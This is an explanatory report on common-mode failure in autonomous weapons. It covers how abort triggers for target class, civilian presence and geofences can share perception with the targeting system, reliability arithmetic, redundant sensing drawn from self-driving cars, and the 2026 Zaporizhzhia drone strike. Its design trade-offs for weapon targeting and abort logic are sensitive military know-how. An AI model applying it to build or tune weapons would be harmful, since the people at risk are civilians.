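# Common-mode failure between abort triggers and perception in autonomous weapons

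## What an abort trigger must perceive, and how it can fail with the weapon

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Its designers can give it abort triggers, which are conditions that make the weapon break off an attack once its software judges them true. Typical triggers are a target of the wrong kind, civilians close to the target, and a position outside the permitted area. The weapon can detect these conditions only through its sensors and the software that interprets their data, and these may be the same sensors and software that steer it. If they are, one perceptual error can both start a wrong attack and keep the abort trigger from stopping it. Safety engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats two safeguards that the designers had counted as separate.

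Some engineers would give the trigger its own sensors and models. Others would keep one perception system and check the evidence behind its outputs, or set limits on time and place before launch, or leave the final judgment to a human. All four remedies are meant to reduce how often the trigger fails to abort a mistaken attack.

### The weapon and its parts

Diplomats have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US definition depends on the operator's role, not the machine's sophistication, and counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar test. Britain's 2017 military doctrine was much stricter, requiring a machine to understand "higher-level" intent, which would exclude a drone trained to find one kind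 of vehicle. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares these definitions. The US definition is the useful one for abort triggers because it depends on whether a person must act between the machine's choice of target and the strike. It dates from January 2023 and may not last. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive containing it within 90 days and review the directive every year after that.

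Boulanin and Verbruggen divide a weapon's operation into three steps: sense, decide and act. In the first step, perception, sensors collect raw signals, and software turns them into claims such as "tank", "person" or "position". Much of this software matches patterns in the data against stored examples. In the second step, software called the policy, often learned from data, decides what the weapon does next. Motors, control surfaces and the warhead carry out the third step.

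Errors enter at the first step, and they can look strange to a human. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues in which a change too small for the eye to notice could switch a picture's label from the correct "lion" to "library". The policy receives only the label, so if the label is wrong, even a flawless policy will do the wrong thing.

### Conditions that need recognition and conditions that don't

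Some abort conditions need almost no perception. A timer that ends an attack twenty minutes after launch counts the ticks of an oscillator. A pressure switch that disarms a torpedo below a set depth responds to the force of water on a membrane. Either device can break, but neither has to identify anything, and an engineer can test it thousands of times on a bench.

However, such devices measure something other than what people care about. Boulanin and Verbruggen use the landmine as an example of the simplest kind of control rule: if the weight on the mine is between X and Y kilograms, detonate. That rule is easy to judge, but it can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer of the same weight.

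A semantic condition is one that a machine can judge only by recognising what something is, such as "the target is not a tank" or "a civilian is present". Checking it requires a model that maps pixels, heat or radar echoes to a category, because no instrument detects civilians directly, as a barometer measures pressure. The check is therefore open to every kind of error the model can make.

Position can be either kind of condition, depending on how the weapon navigates. A satellite receiver computes its location from the travel times of radio signals, which involves no recognition. Where jamming blocks those signals, a weapon may instead compare its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. Tomahawk cruise missiles carried a system of this kind in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of autonomous guidance in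 Russian long-range weapons. For a weapon that navigates this way, "outside the permitted area" is a semantic condition too, because checking it depends on recognising a place.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon that cannot stay within the intended time, area and other constraints to end the engagement or obtain further operator input. It does not specify which kind of condition designers should use or how the weapon should detect that it has gone outside those constraints.

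### Three triggers, from signal to stop

Suppose a drone is permitted to attack tanks. A detector marks the region of a camera frame that holds an object, and a classifier turns the pixels in that region into scores, say 0.94 for tank, 0.04 for lorry and 0.02 for tractor. The policy checks that the top label is on the permitted list and steers the drone toward the object. The abort trigger has its own rule, to stop the attack if the target's class is not on the list, but it gets the class from the same classifier.

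Suppose the object is a tractor with a long boom, unlike any tractor in the training data (engineers call this an out-of-distribution input), and the classifier labels it a tank. The policy attacks because the label is "tank". The trigger compares the same label with the list, finds no mismatch and does not abort the attack. Both pieces of code have run as written, but the trigger cannot catch the wrong label, which is the error it was there to catch, because it relies on that label itself.

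The trigger can still catch other errors. If the tracking software slips from a tank to the car beside it, and the classifier correctly labels the car, the trigger will stop the attack. The label may also change as the drone gets closer and the object fills more of the frame, which could let the trigger catch an earlier mistake. A stricter confidence threshold is the obvious repair, but it can still let errors through when the classifier is wrong and nearly certain. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite work by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who produced images that no human could recognise but that vision software assigned to a familiar category with over 99 per cent confidence.

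The civilian detector can still fail with the weapon if both rely on the drone's only camera, although it seems a better design because it can have its own model and output. Engineers might train it only on people, and it might be excellent at finding them. But if a person is hidden behind a parked van, the frame contains no pixels of that person. The detector returns "no person", which is correct for the image it received, and the policy continues towards a target that appears to be alone. Improving the model would not fix this, because the information never reached it.

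This gets worse towards the end of the flight, because the camera covers a narrower strip as the weapon nears the target. With a 60-degree field of view, the strip is about 115 metres wide at a distance of 100 metres and under 12 metres wide at 10. Somebody who walks towards the target at that stage may come within range of the fragments without entering the frame. The trigger also lets the attack continue whenever the detector's output is empty, and that output is the same whether the street is empty or the view is blocked.

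A geofence is a programmed boundary that the weapon must not cross or strike beyond. The trigger compares the weapon's estimated position with the boundary and stops the attack if the estimate falls outside. Suppose the permitted area ends at a north–south road, a village lies 300 metres east of the road, and the position estimate has drifted 400 metres too far west. Over the village, the weapon computes that it is 100 metres inside the permitted area. The policy has brought it there because it steers by the same estimate. The geofence does not stop the attack, because the error has in effect moved the whole boundary 400 metres east.

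An error in the other direction can cause a false abort. If the position estimate drifts 400 metres too far east, a weapon still 300 metres inside the permitted area computes that it has crossed the road and abandons an attack its commander had allowed. Making any trigger more sensitive reduces missed aborts but increases false ones, which limits how sensitive a designer can make it.

### What two channels can share

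A channel is a path from a sensor to a decision. The block diagram shows the policy's perception and the abort trigger as separate channels. Sometimes the second channel is a monitor, a component that watches the policy or its perception and can stop the weapon. In the three examples, the channels overlapped at different points: the classifier's output, the camera, and the position estimate. They can also overlap elsewhere.

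| What both channels use | A fault that reaches both |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Mud on the lens, or glare from a low sun |
| Viewing angle | A wall that hides the same doorway from two cameras mounted side by side |
| Processing | Compression that smooths away a small figure before either model receives the frame |
| Model weights | Two copies of one network that turn the same pixels into the same wrong label |
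| Training data and labels | Two different networks that learned from the same mislabelled pictures |
| Map or target library | An old map that omits a new housing estate |
| Computer | Overheating that freezes the trigger while the weapon flies on its last command |
| Clock | A slow clock that delays a time limit and also corrupts a position computed from speed and elapsed time |

In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand and Lundteigen split a shared failure into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault or event, such as fog. The coupling factor is whatever makes several parts vulnerable to it, such as both channels relying on visible light. A designer can address either one, but nobody can remove fog from a battlefield, so for weapons much of the effort must go into reducing the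 coupling. The standard method is diversity, which means building the two channels differently so that they fail in different situations. Rausand and Lundteigen's examples of coupling factors go beyond hardware and software to include shared staff, procedures and environment. A shared environment is hard to avoid, because two channels on one drone fly through the same weather towards the same street.

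Their slides list common-mode failure as a subcategory of common-cause failure, strictly the case where the parts fail in the same way. A policy that attacks and a trigger that stays silent share a false claim, such as "tank", "no person" or "inside the area", and at that level they fail in the same way, though one could argue that their responses are different failures.

*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, points out that running identical copies of a program on identical inputs gives no protection against a software fault. Duplication often helps with mechanical parts because two identical valves wear at different speeds, so the second will probably work on the day the first one sticks. The paper cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two inertial reference units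 with the same hardware and software. A number overflowed and the active unit shut down, as designed. The backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason.

A long service record is also weak evidence against common-mode failure. Ashmore and colleagues describe an Airbus A330 that landed at Taipei in June 2020, where all three primary flight control computers failed at almost the same time at touchdown, disabling the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no observed fault of this kind.

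Feeding the same program from different sensors helps, but Ashmore and colleagues think the gain is limited, because sensors that work properly sample the same or a very similar situation. Two cameras a hand's width apart, for example, deliver nearly the same picture of a tractor. Writing the software separately for each channel helps more, but it cannot correct a mistake in the requirement that both versions implement. If the specification for both channels counts every tracked vehicle as a tank, both will attack bulldozers, however well the two teams write their software.

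### The arithmetic of a shared error

The basic formula has two factors:

rate of unstopped wrong attacks = policy error rate × conditional miss rate

The policy error rate is the share of attacks that the policy gets wrong. The conditional miss rate is the share of those wrong attacks in which the abort trigger does not activate. The formula therefore uses the miss rate in scenes where the policy has already failed, which are likely to be dark, cluttered or unfamiliar. A developer may know that a civilian detector misses 1% of people in a standard set of pictures, but that figure is an average over all sorts of scenes.

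Imagine 10,000 attacks by a weapon whose policy errs 1% of the time, so that 100 of them are wrong. If the trigger is independent of the policy and misses 1%, it stops 99 of the 100 and lets one through:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Next, suppose that a tenth of the policy's errors come from a cause that also silences the trigger. Ten of the 100 wrong attacks then get through for certain. The trigger treats the other 90 as before and misses 1% of them, which adds 0.9. The total is 10.9 in 10,000:

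0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109, or about 1.1 in 1,000

If the trigger shares every error, as the target-class check does with the classifier's mistakes, all 100 get through. The rate is then 1 in 100, the same as with no trigger.

So an overlap of one tenth leaves about eleven times as many attacks unstopped as independence would. Reducing the overlap helps more here than improving the trigger. Cutting the trigger's own miss rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, would reduce the unstopped attacks only from 10.9 to 10.1, while halving the overlap, with the miss rate still at 1%, would reduce them to about 6.

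The standard version of this calculation in reliability engineering is the beta-factor model, which Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen explain that β, which corresponds to the "tenth" above, is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause. In their formula for two redundant channels, the independent part of the failure rate is squared, which makes it tiny, but the shared part is not. The shared part is the same in their formula for three channels that decide by majority. The model assumes that a common cause disables every channel, so adding a third trigger of the same kind would not reduce the shared part.

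For sensors in industrial safety systems, a checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives β values between 1% and 10%. With the numbers above, that would mean between 2 and 11 unstopped wrong attacks in 10,000. Applying these values to a weapon would be rash, because the checklist was designed for plant equipment such as pressure sensors, not learned classifiers, and Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that its scores seem somewhat arbitrary. Measured rates of shared error between perception models are a better guide. If a trigger reads the policy's own classifier, β is 100% for classification errors.

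The formula leaves out false aborts. A trigger that stopped every attack would have a conditional miss rate of zero, but nobody would field the weapon. A claimed miss rate therefore means little unless we also know how many permitted attacks the trigger would stop at the same setting.

### A drone with little room for independence

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small drone that resembles a model aeroplane, exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported the findings of the Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the debris. By their account, operators programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, and when it got close, it picked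 its exact target itself. The target was most likely propane tanks, which the drone's developers had trained it to recognise.

According to these investigators, the drones that struck the city had cameras but no antenna. An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, made the targeting decisions. The minicomputer held terrain images for keeping the drone on course, and code that showed which kinds of target it had been trained to attack. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

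Some of this evidence is indirect. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

Still, the layout would give an engineer few ways to build an abort trigger that is independent of the targeting system. A target-class check added to this drone would use the same cameras and small computer, and also the same classifier unless somebody trained a second model. A civilian detector would have the same blind spots as the targeting software. A geofence would depend on matching the camera's view to stored terrain images, at least if the drone had no other way to fix its position, so a bad match would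 cause errors in both the steering and the geofence. The drone also could not get a decision from a person, because it has no means of receiving an answer. Of the conditions discussed so far, only a timer would work without the cameras, and it would still need its own clock and its own way to disarm the warhead if the computer froze.

A second computer would not solve much by itself. Molfar Intelligence Institute describes a navigation module called Susanin, used on Molniya drones among others, that matches terrain on a board the size of a credit card. Boards like that are cheap and light enough to duplicate, but if one camera fed both, a wall or a patch of glare would still hide the same person from both.

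This evidence does not prove that the Zaporizhzhia strike was a common-mode failure. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone exploded before reaching its target, after failing to get round a building near the gas station. Neither Kramer nor The Insider, Meduza or Gizmodo reports whether the drone had any abort logic, so there may have been no trigger to fail. The crash could also have come from poor obstacle avoidance, a navigation error or a gust of wind rather than a mistaken label.

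Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks. If so, even a perfect target-class check would have allowed the attack, because propane tanks would have been on the permitted list.

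## The case for separate sensors and models

On a drone that carries only cameras, like the Molniya, the same glare can disable both the targeting and the abort trigger. Advocates of separate channels would give the trigger a sensor that works by different physics and its own model to interpret the data. Low sun can blind a camera, but it doesn't affect a radar, which emits radio waves and times their echoes. If the two channels seldom fail in the same scene, the second should catch most of the first one's mistakes, as long as it can stop the attack by itself.

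Car makers have developed this view furthest, because a self-driving car must also decide from its sensors when to stop. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) classified more than 2,500 cases from 2021 in which self-driving test cars in California dropped out of automated mode. Shortcomings such as a missed pedestrian or a wrong prediction caused these dropouts five times as often as technical faults. A second copy of the same system would do little about such shortcomings.

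Adding a sensor doesn't by itself create a second channel. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), a paper from the chip maker Intel, describes the usual design, in which software merges data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into one picture of the surroundings. The software needs all three inputs, so this works well only until mud covers the camera or a metal plate on the road interferes with the radar. Weast would instead build one subsystem that can drive on cameras alone and another that can drive on radar and lidar. Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, sells a design of this kind, and its *True Redundancy* stresses that each subsystem builds its own model of the world.

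Weapon makers have combined sensors for decades. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell releases submunitions that search for vehicles with infrared and millimetre-wave radar sensors, and Britain's Brimstone missile can carry both a radar and a laser seeker. But sensors that feed one joint decision are still a single channel in Weast's sense. An abort trigger is separate only if one sensor's result is enough to stop the attack, even when the combined sensor data support attacking.

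### From p to p squared

If two channels fail independently, each with probability p, both fail together with probability p × p. Weast estimates that human drivers cause an injury accident about twice in 100,000 hours, and uses that rate as his starting point, so p = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Two independent sensing systems that each failed at that rate would fail together with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 50,000 times less often than either one alone.

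Squaring also makes testing seem feasible. To reach one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours, Weast requires each subsystem to fail only once in 10,000 hours, which a fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate in a few months. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* likewise puts the data requirement at tens of thousands of hours, compared with millions for a merged system. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, a 2021 paper on redundant neural networks, derives a similar reduction in testing, but only if the subsystems are independent.

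Two channels fail independently if the second is equally likely to fail whether or not the first has failed. An independent abort trigger would have the same miss rate in scenes where perception fails as it has over all scenes.

Mobileye's engineers use a weaker assumption in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They allow the joint failure probability to exceed the independent value by some factor c:

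P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

With three subsystems and a majority vote, the chance of missing a danger is then at most 3cp². In the earlier example, where a tenth of the policy's errors also kept the trigger from firing, c is roughly 10. If the channels share every failure, c rises to 1/p and the bound becomes 3p, so the second channel provides no benefit.

The paper bases its case for a small c on physics rather than measurements. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the paper predicts different errors: the camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report a "ghost" object that isn't there. This difference would help a civilian trigger, since a ghost person causes only a needless abort. It would help a target-class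 trigger less, because a ghost that resembles a tank would confirm the wrong target.

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much a slight dependence between sensors raises a system's error rate. It models three identical sensors under a majority vote, each with one dangerous error in 10 million hours. With full independence, the system errs 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ times an hour. A correlation of 10⁻⁵ between errors raises that rate by a factor of about 7 million, to 3 × 10⁻¹² an hour. For errors this rare, that correlation means that when one sensor errs, a second also errs in about one of every 100,000 cases.

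This result gives some support to separate channels, because even with correlation the system is about 30,000 times better than one sensor alone. But a correlation as low as 10⁻⁵ is a demanding assumption, and Berk and colleagues chose the value for illustration.

### A second channel for each trigger

A thermal imager or a radar could check the camera's classification of the target. A tank that has just been moving has a hot exhaust, and its metal hull returns a strong radar echo. A microphone could pick up the engine, though the noise of the drone's own propeller would interfere. But the tractor with the long boom, which the classifier mistook for a tank, also has a hot diesel engine and a metal body. A thermal model that can only distinguish vehicles from background would confirm the mistake.

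Berk and colleagues distinguish complementary sensors from redundant ones. A camera that classifies objects and a radar that locates them are complementary because they supply different types of information. To be redundant, the second channel must be able to tell a tank from a tractor on its own, which requires collecting thermal or radar examples of both. Even then, the two channels would not be fully independent. Thermal imagers can work through some smoke that blocks visible light, but armies also have smoke designed to block infrared. Errors in a shared target library would also affect both models.

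Thermal imaging is perhaps the most natural second channel for detecting people, since a warm body stands out against cool ground even when an ordinary camera's image is black. The contrast shrinks on a hot afternoon, when the ground may be as warm as skin. Radar works in darkness and fog, but a person who stands still is hard to separate from the clutter around them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a similar problem on roads, where algorithms sometimes struggle to separate static objects from the background, so radar and lidar may both fail to recognise the same stationary object. A roof is a worse obstacle because it hides the people beneath it from a camera, a thermal imager and most radars small enough for a drone.

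The boundary trigger has better options because a satellite receiver, a terrain-matching camera and an inertial unit can each estimate position in a different way. The inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation and works out how far the weapon has moved from a known starting point. It needs no outside signal, so jamming can't disturb it, but its errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five.

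In the earlier geofence example, the weapon's position estimate had drifted 400 metres to the west. An inertial check that started from a good position a minute before would easily expose that error. A check that started five minutes before might not, because its own error would be just as large. Engineers usually correct the inertial estimate with satellite positions, but if the receiver accepts a false signal, the correction moves both estimates together. The designer therefore has to keep one of them uncorrected. All three methods compare the position with the same stored boundary, so none can detect that somebody entered the wrong coordinates.

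A small experiment supports the idea that such sensors fail differently. *AVD* (2026), a study of a remotely operated wheelchair, recorded a lidar and an inertial sensor as separate channels. Covering the lidar's aperture degraded only the lidar, while vibration degraded the inertial sensor and had little effect on the lidar. The log also contains a single case in which only one channel dropped out. *AVD* acknowledges that these results don't establish independence, because the two channels shared power and the main computer.

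Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of faults in cameras, lidars and radars. They find it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when the condition is isolated, such as when the sun blinds a camera but the radar beside it still works. The assumption can fail when software freezes or delays the data, or when a calibration error shifts the measurements while every sensor still appears healthy. Causes can also combine, for example when a cracked lens lets in moisture. On a weapon, a rough launch could bend the mount that holds both sensors, so that each gives a clear picture of slightly the wrong place.

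### Letting either channel abort

The p-squared argument assumes independence, but it also assumes that one working channel is enough to prevent the harm. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) makes this second assumption an explicit condition for lowering the test target of each channel in a car. In a weapon, this means either channel can abort the attack on its own. If both had to agree, one blind sensor could prevent the abort.

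The price is more false aborts. Suppose each channel falsely aborts 5% of permitted attacks, and the two do so independently. A permitted attack goes ahead only if neither channel stops it, which happens in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases. The other 9.75% end in a false abort, nearly twice the rate of one channel. Assume also that each channel misses 20% of the policy's wrong attacks, again independently. Different voting rules then give these results:

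| Rule for aborting | Permitted attacks stopped | Wrong attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 5% | 20% |
| Either of two channels | 9.75% | 4% |
| Both of two channels | 0.25% | 36% |
| At least two of three channels | 0.7% | 10.4% |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 attacks are wrong. Moving from one channel to the either-may-abort rule reduces unstopped wrong attacks from 20 to 4, but raises false aborts among the 9,900 permitted attacks from 495 to about 965. The weapon's owner loses roughly 29 permitted attacks for each additional wrong attack stopped. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of missing a target and on whether a drone can return after an abort or has to crash.

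Car makers face the same trade-off. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025), letting any one of three sensors trigger braking makes unnecessary braking three times as likely. If each sensor had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the combined chance would be 14.3%, slightly less than triple because some false alarms would coincide.

Dependence between the channels lowers the pair's false-abort rate but raises its miss rate. If the channels always raised false alarms together and always missed the same wrong attacks, the pair would have the same error rates as a single channel, 5% for false aborts and 20% for misses. A low false-abort rate for the pair may therefore mean that the channels are less separate than they look.

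A majority vote of three needs a third sensor and doesn't suit every kind of output, although it looks attractive in the table. Fu and colleagues point out that channels with different designs normally give somewhat different answers even when they all work, so a vote that expects identical answers will fail. For such cases, Mobileye proposes a primary system that makes a prediction, a guardian that judges whether it is valid, and a fallback that takes over if it isn't. If each fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the combined error probability is of the order of ε². The fallback can be much simpler in a weapon than in a car, which has to keep steering. The weapon only has to break off its attack, although it still needs somewhere safe to go.

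Designers must also decide how to treat a second channel that delivers no data. Under a veto rule, the attack continues unless the channel detects a reason to stop, so if a thermal imager fails, the attack continues without that protection for the people below. Under a confirmation rule, the attack continues only if the channel positively identifies a permitted target, so a failed imager stops it. Confirmation suits the target's class, but it is harder to apply to civilians, because their absence produces no signal to confirm. The nearest substitute is proof that the sensor is working and has a clear view of the whole danger area. *AVD* specifies, but does not implement, a similar check for its wheelchair that stops remote driving if the front camera or the lidar stops sending data.

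### What agreement between channels proves

A monitor can also compare the two perception systems continuously and react when they disagree. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for a model car as part of a safety design called a "dependability cage". One perception component used a stereo camera and the other a lidar camera. Each listed the objects it detected, with their class, size, distance, time of detection and confidence.

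The monitor calculates a safety zone around the car from its speed, steering angle and other data, and ignores objects outside it. It also discards detections that are too old, since the two sensors run at different rates. It then compares the remaining detections and counts two objects as a match if their class, distance, width and height are similar enough. If an object has no match, the monitor reports an inconsistency, which should trigger a safe reaction by the car. Aslam and colleagues left the design of that reaction to later work.

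They tested the monitor in three scenes with a stationary car, built at one-eighth scale:

- A wooden dummy stood outside the safety zone, where only the lidar camera detected it. The monitor reported consistency, as intended.
- The dummy stood inside the zone, and again only the lidar camera detected it. The monitor reported an inconsistency.
- Both sensors detected a traffic light inside the zone, and the monitor reported consistency.

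The monitor's logic worked in the three static scenes, but these tests don't give an error rate. None of the scenes included an object inside the zone that both sensors missed or both mislabelled. The monitor would have passed a scene where both missed the object, because it treats two empty lists as consistent. For a weapon, the missed object could be the person behind the van. The two components had different sensors but were not fully separate, because both used the same type of object detector, YOLO Nano, and the distances came from the lidar camera.

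Agreement between channels is evidence against an error only if that error could have made them disagree. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, gives a clear example from outside robotics. His software compared two public catalogues of objects in orbit and calculated seven totals twice, once in Python and once with database queries. The two methods agreed on all seven, but three were wrong. The worst was 932, where the best later count was 220. Both methods had imported the same definitions, which treated codes for events such as docking as if they meant "still in orbit".

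Two target recognisers that share a library could fail in this way, however different their sensors. Rovai also asked language models to write an independent check for the faulty total, and in 72 of 75 attempts the new code reproduced the error. This result comes from one program and one family of mistakes, so it doesn't show how often redundant checks fail. But it suggests that a developer who shows a coding model the first channel and asks for a second may get new code with the same assumptions.

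### Fitting a second channel to a cheap drone

The practical objection is that a small expendable drone has little room for a separate sensor and model. Another sensor adds weight, draws power and needs computing capacity, all of which reduce range or payload. Even Aslam and colleagues, working indoors with a model car, gave up a high-resolution 3D lidar because the power supply was too weak. If a second channel also raises the price of a drone by a quarter, a fixed budget buys a fifth fewer drones. With the false-abort rates above, the force would then carry out about 24% fewer permitted attacks than before.

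One reply is that the second channel can be crude. Fu and colleagues ran three driving systems through the same simulated scenario and concluded that even an advanced system has weaknesses that another system, possibly a less advanced one, can cover. Similarly, a drone's coarse thermal sensor might detect a crowd in the dark even if it can't identify a tank. Its value as a second channel depends on how it performs in the scenes where the camera fails.

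The other reply is to move the second channel off the weapon. A larger reconnaissance aircraft could carry a good thermal imager and radar, serve several attack drones and view the street from another angle, which would help detect the person behind the van. But its abort signal has to reach the weapon. Jamming disables the trigger if the weapon continues whenever the link is silent, and causes false aborts if the weapon attacks only while it keeps receiving a permission signal. Neither arrangement would have worked on the Zaporizhzhia drones, which had no antenna.

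A check at the launch site avoids the radio link. Before take-off, a separate model on a full-sized computer could examine recent radar or satellite images and block the launch if it didn't find the expected target. But the result becomes outdated during the flight. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 840 metres in ten minutes, so the check is far more useful for confirming the position of a fixed radar station than for detecting people who may be standing next to it when the drone arrives.

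## The case for checking the evidence behind a shared perception

A cheap drone may have no room for a second sensor and a second model, and some safety engineers doubt that a second model would help much even if it fit. Telling a tank from a tractor takes a large learned network. If nobody can verify one network that large, nobody can verify a second, and the developer still has to find out how often the two fail together. These engineers would let the policy and the abort trigger share one perception system, but would add a small program that blocks the attack unless that system supplies adequate evidence for it. The program only tests the evidence and doesn't have to recognise anything itself, so it can be short enough for people to prove it correct.

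### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

The mathematical support for this idea comes from nuclear safety. Sizewell B, a power station in England, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too much to plausibly call free of faults, so it was required to fail at most once in every 1,000 occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and does far less, so an engineer might reasonably claim that its design has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, calculate how much such a claim strengthens the case that the two systems together are reliable.

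They call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Since nobody can be certain of that, they work with the probability that the channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. If either channel can make the system safe by itself, then:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

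The proof is short. If the simple channel is perfect, the pair can't fail. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex channel does. So both fail only when the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. For known values of the two probabilities, these events are independent, because the simple channel's design either contains a fault or doesn't, and that stays the same from one demand to the next, whether or not the complex channel fails. We can therefore multiply the probabilities.

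Engineers can't calculate the probability that two ordinary channels will both fail by multiplying their separate failure probabilities, because a demand that defeats one channel is probably hard for the other as well. The correct formula adds a covariance term, which measures how far the same demands are hard for both channels. Developers seldom know its value.

Littlewood and Rushby extend the result to a monitor that watches a working system, which is closer to a weapon's abort trigger. The earlier weapon's policy gets 100 of 10,000 attacks wrong. If there is a 1% probability that its trigger is imperfect, the bound on unstopped wrong attacks is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Full independence gave the same figure, but this calculation doesn't assume that the policy and the trigger fail in different scenes.

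The figure is an average of two outcomes, though. There is a 99% chance that the trigger has no fault and stops all 100 wrong attacks, and a 1% chance that it has a fault and, in the worst case, stops none. Every weapon with the same software would have the same fault, so buying more weapons doesn't spread the risk.

The assessor also has to allow for causes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstanding about what the system must do. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for these:

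P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. The complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. The result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of it comes from C, and no improvement to either channel can remove that half.

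The analysis of monitors adds a similar term for shared parts such as sensors. On a drone with one camera, this could easily be the largest term, and flawless trigger code would not reduce it.

### Perfect code and the wrong condition

A rule such as "stop if the target's label is not on the permitted list" takes a few lines of code, which a competent team could prove correct. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a thoroughly analysed channel. But even proven code would let the attack on the tractor continue, because the tractor was mislabelled as a permitted target.

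In May 1997, an Airbus A300 operating as American Airlines Flight 903 went into a series of stalls. An onboard monitor checked for faults in a data bus, which carries readings between the aircraft's systems. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that the bus was delivering bad data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor's alarm triggered an automatic reset that blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified, but a high roll rate was a poor indicator of a broken bus.

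They conclude that "perfection" can't describe the match between a monitored condition and the real event behind it. The match is better in some situations than in others, so it has a failure rate, like any ordinary channel. With a semantic condition, nearly all of the risk lies in this match. Using a learned classifier doesn't make the match perfect, because every classifier makes some errors in testing, and a single error disproves perfection.

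The possibly perfect channel is a good model for a timer or a pressure switch. It also fits the part of a geofence that compares coordinates with a boundary, but not the part that estimates the position. It doesn't fit the abort condition "the target is not a tank" as long as judging that condition requires a large network.

### Certified Control

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) faced the same obstacle with self-driving cars in *Certified Control*. They want a monitor to be verifiable, meaning small enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing; tolerant, meaning it intervenes only when the car is in danger; and sensitive, meaning it prevents accidents across a wide range of normal conditions. They argue that a monitor that interprets the sensor data itself can't achieve all three.

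One example is a lidar in falling snow. Snowflakes reflect the laser pulses, so the lidar reports many points just in front of the car even when the road is empty. A monitor that brakes for a handful of close points will brake for snow, so it isn't tolerant. If it brakes only when more than 10% of the points are close, it will miss a motorcycle that accounts for a smaller share, so it isn't sensitive. Software that separates snowflakes from motorcycles could solve both problems but would make the monitor hard to verify.

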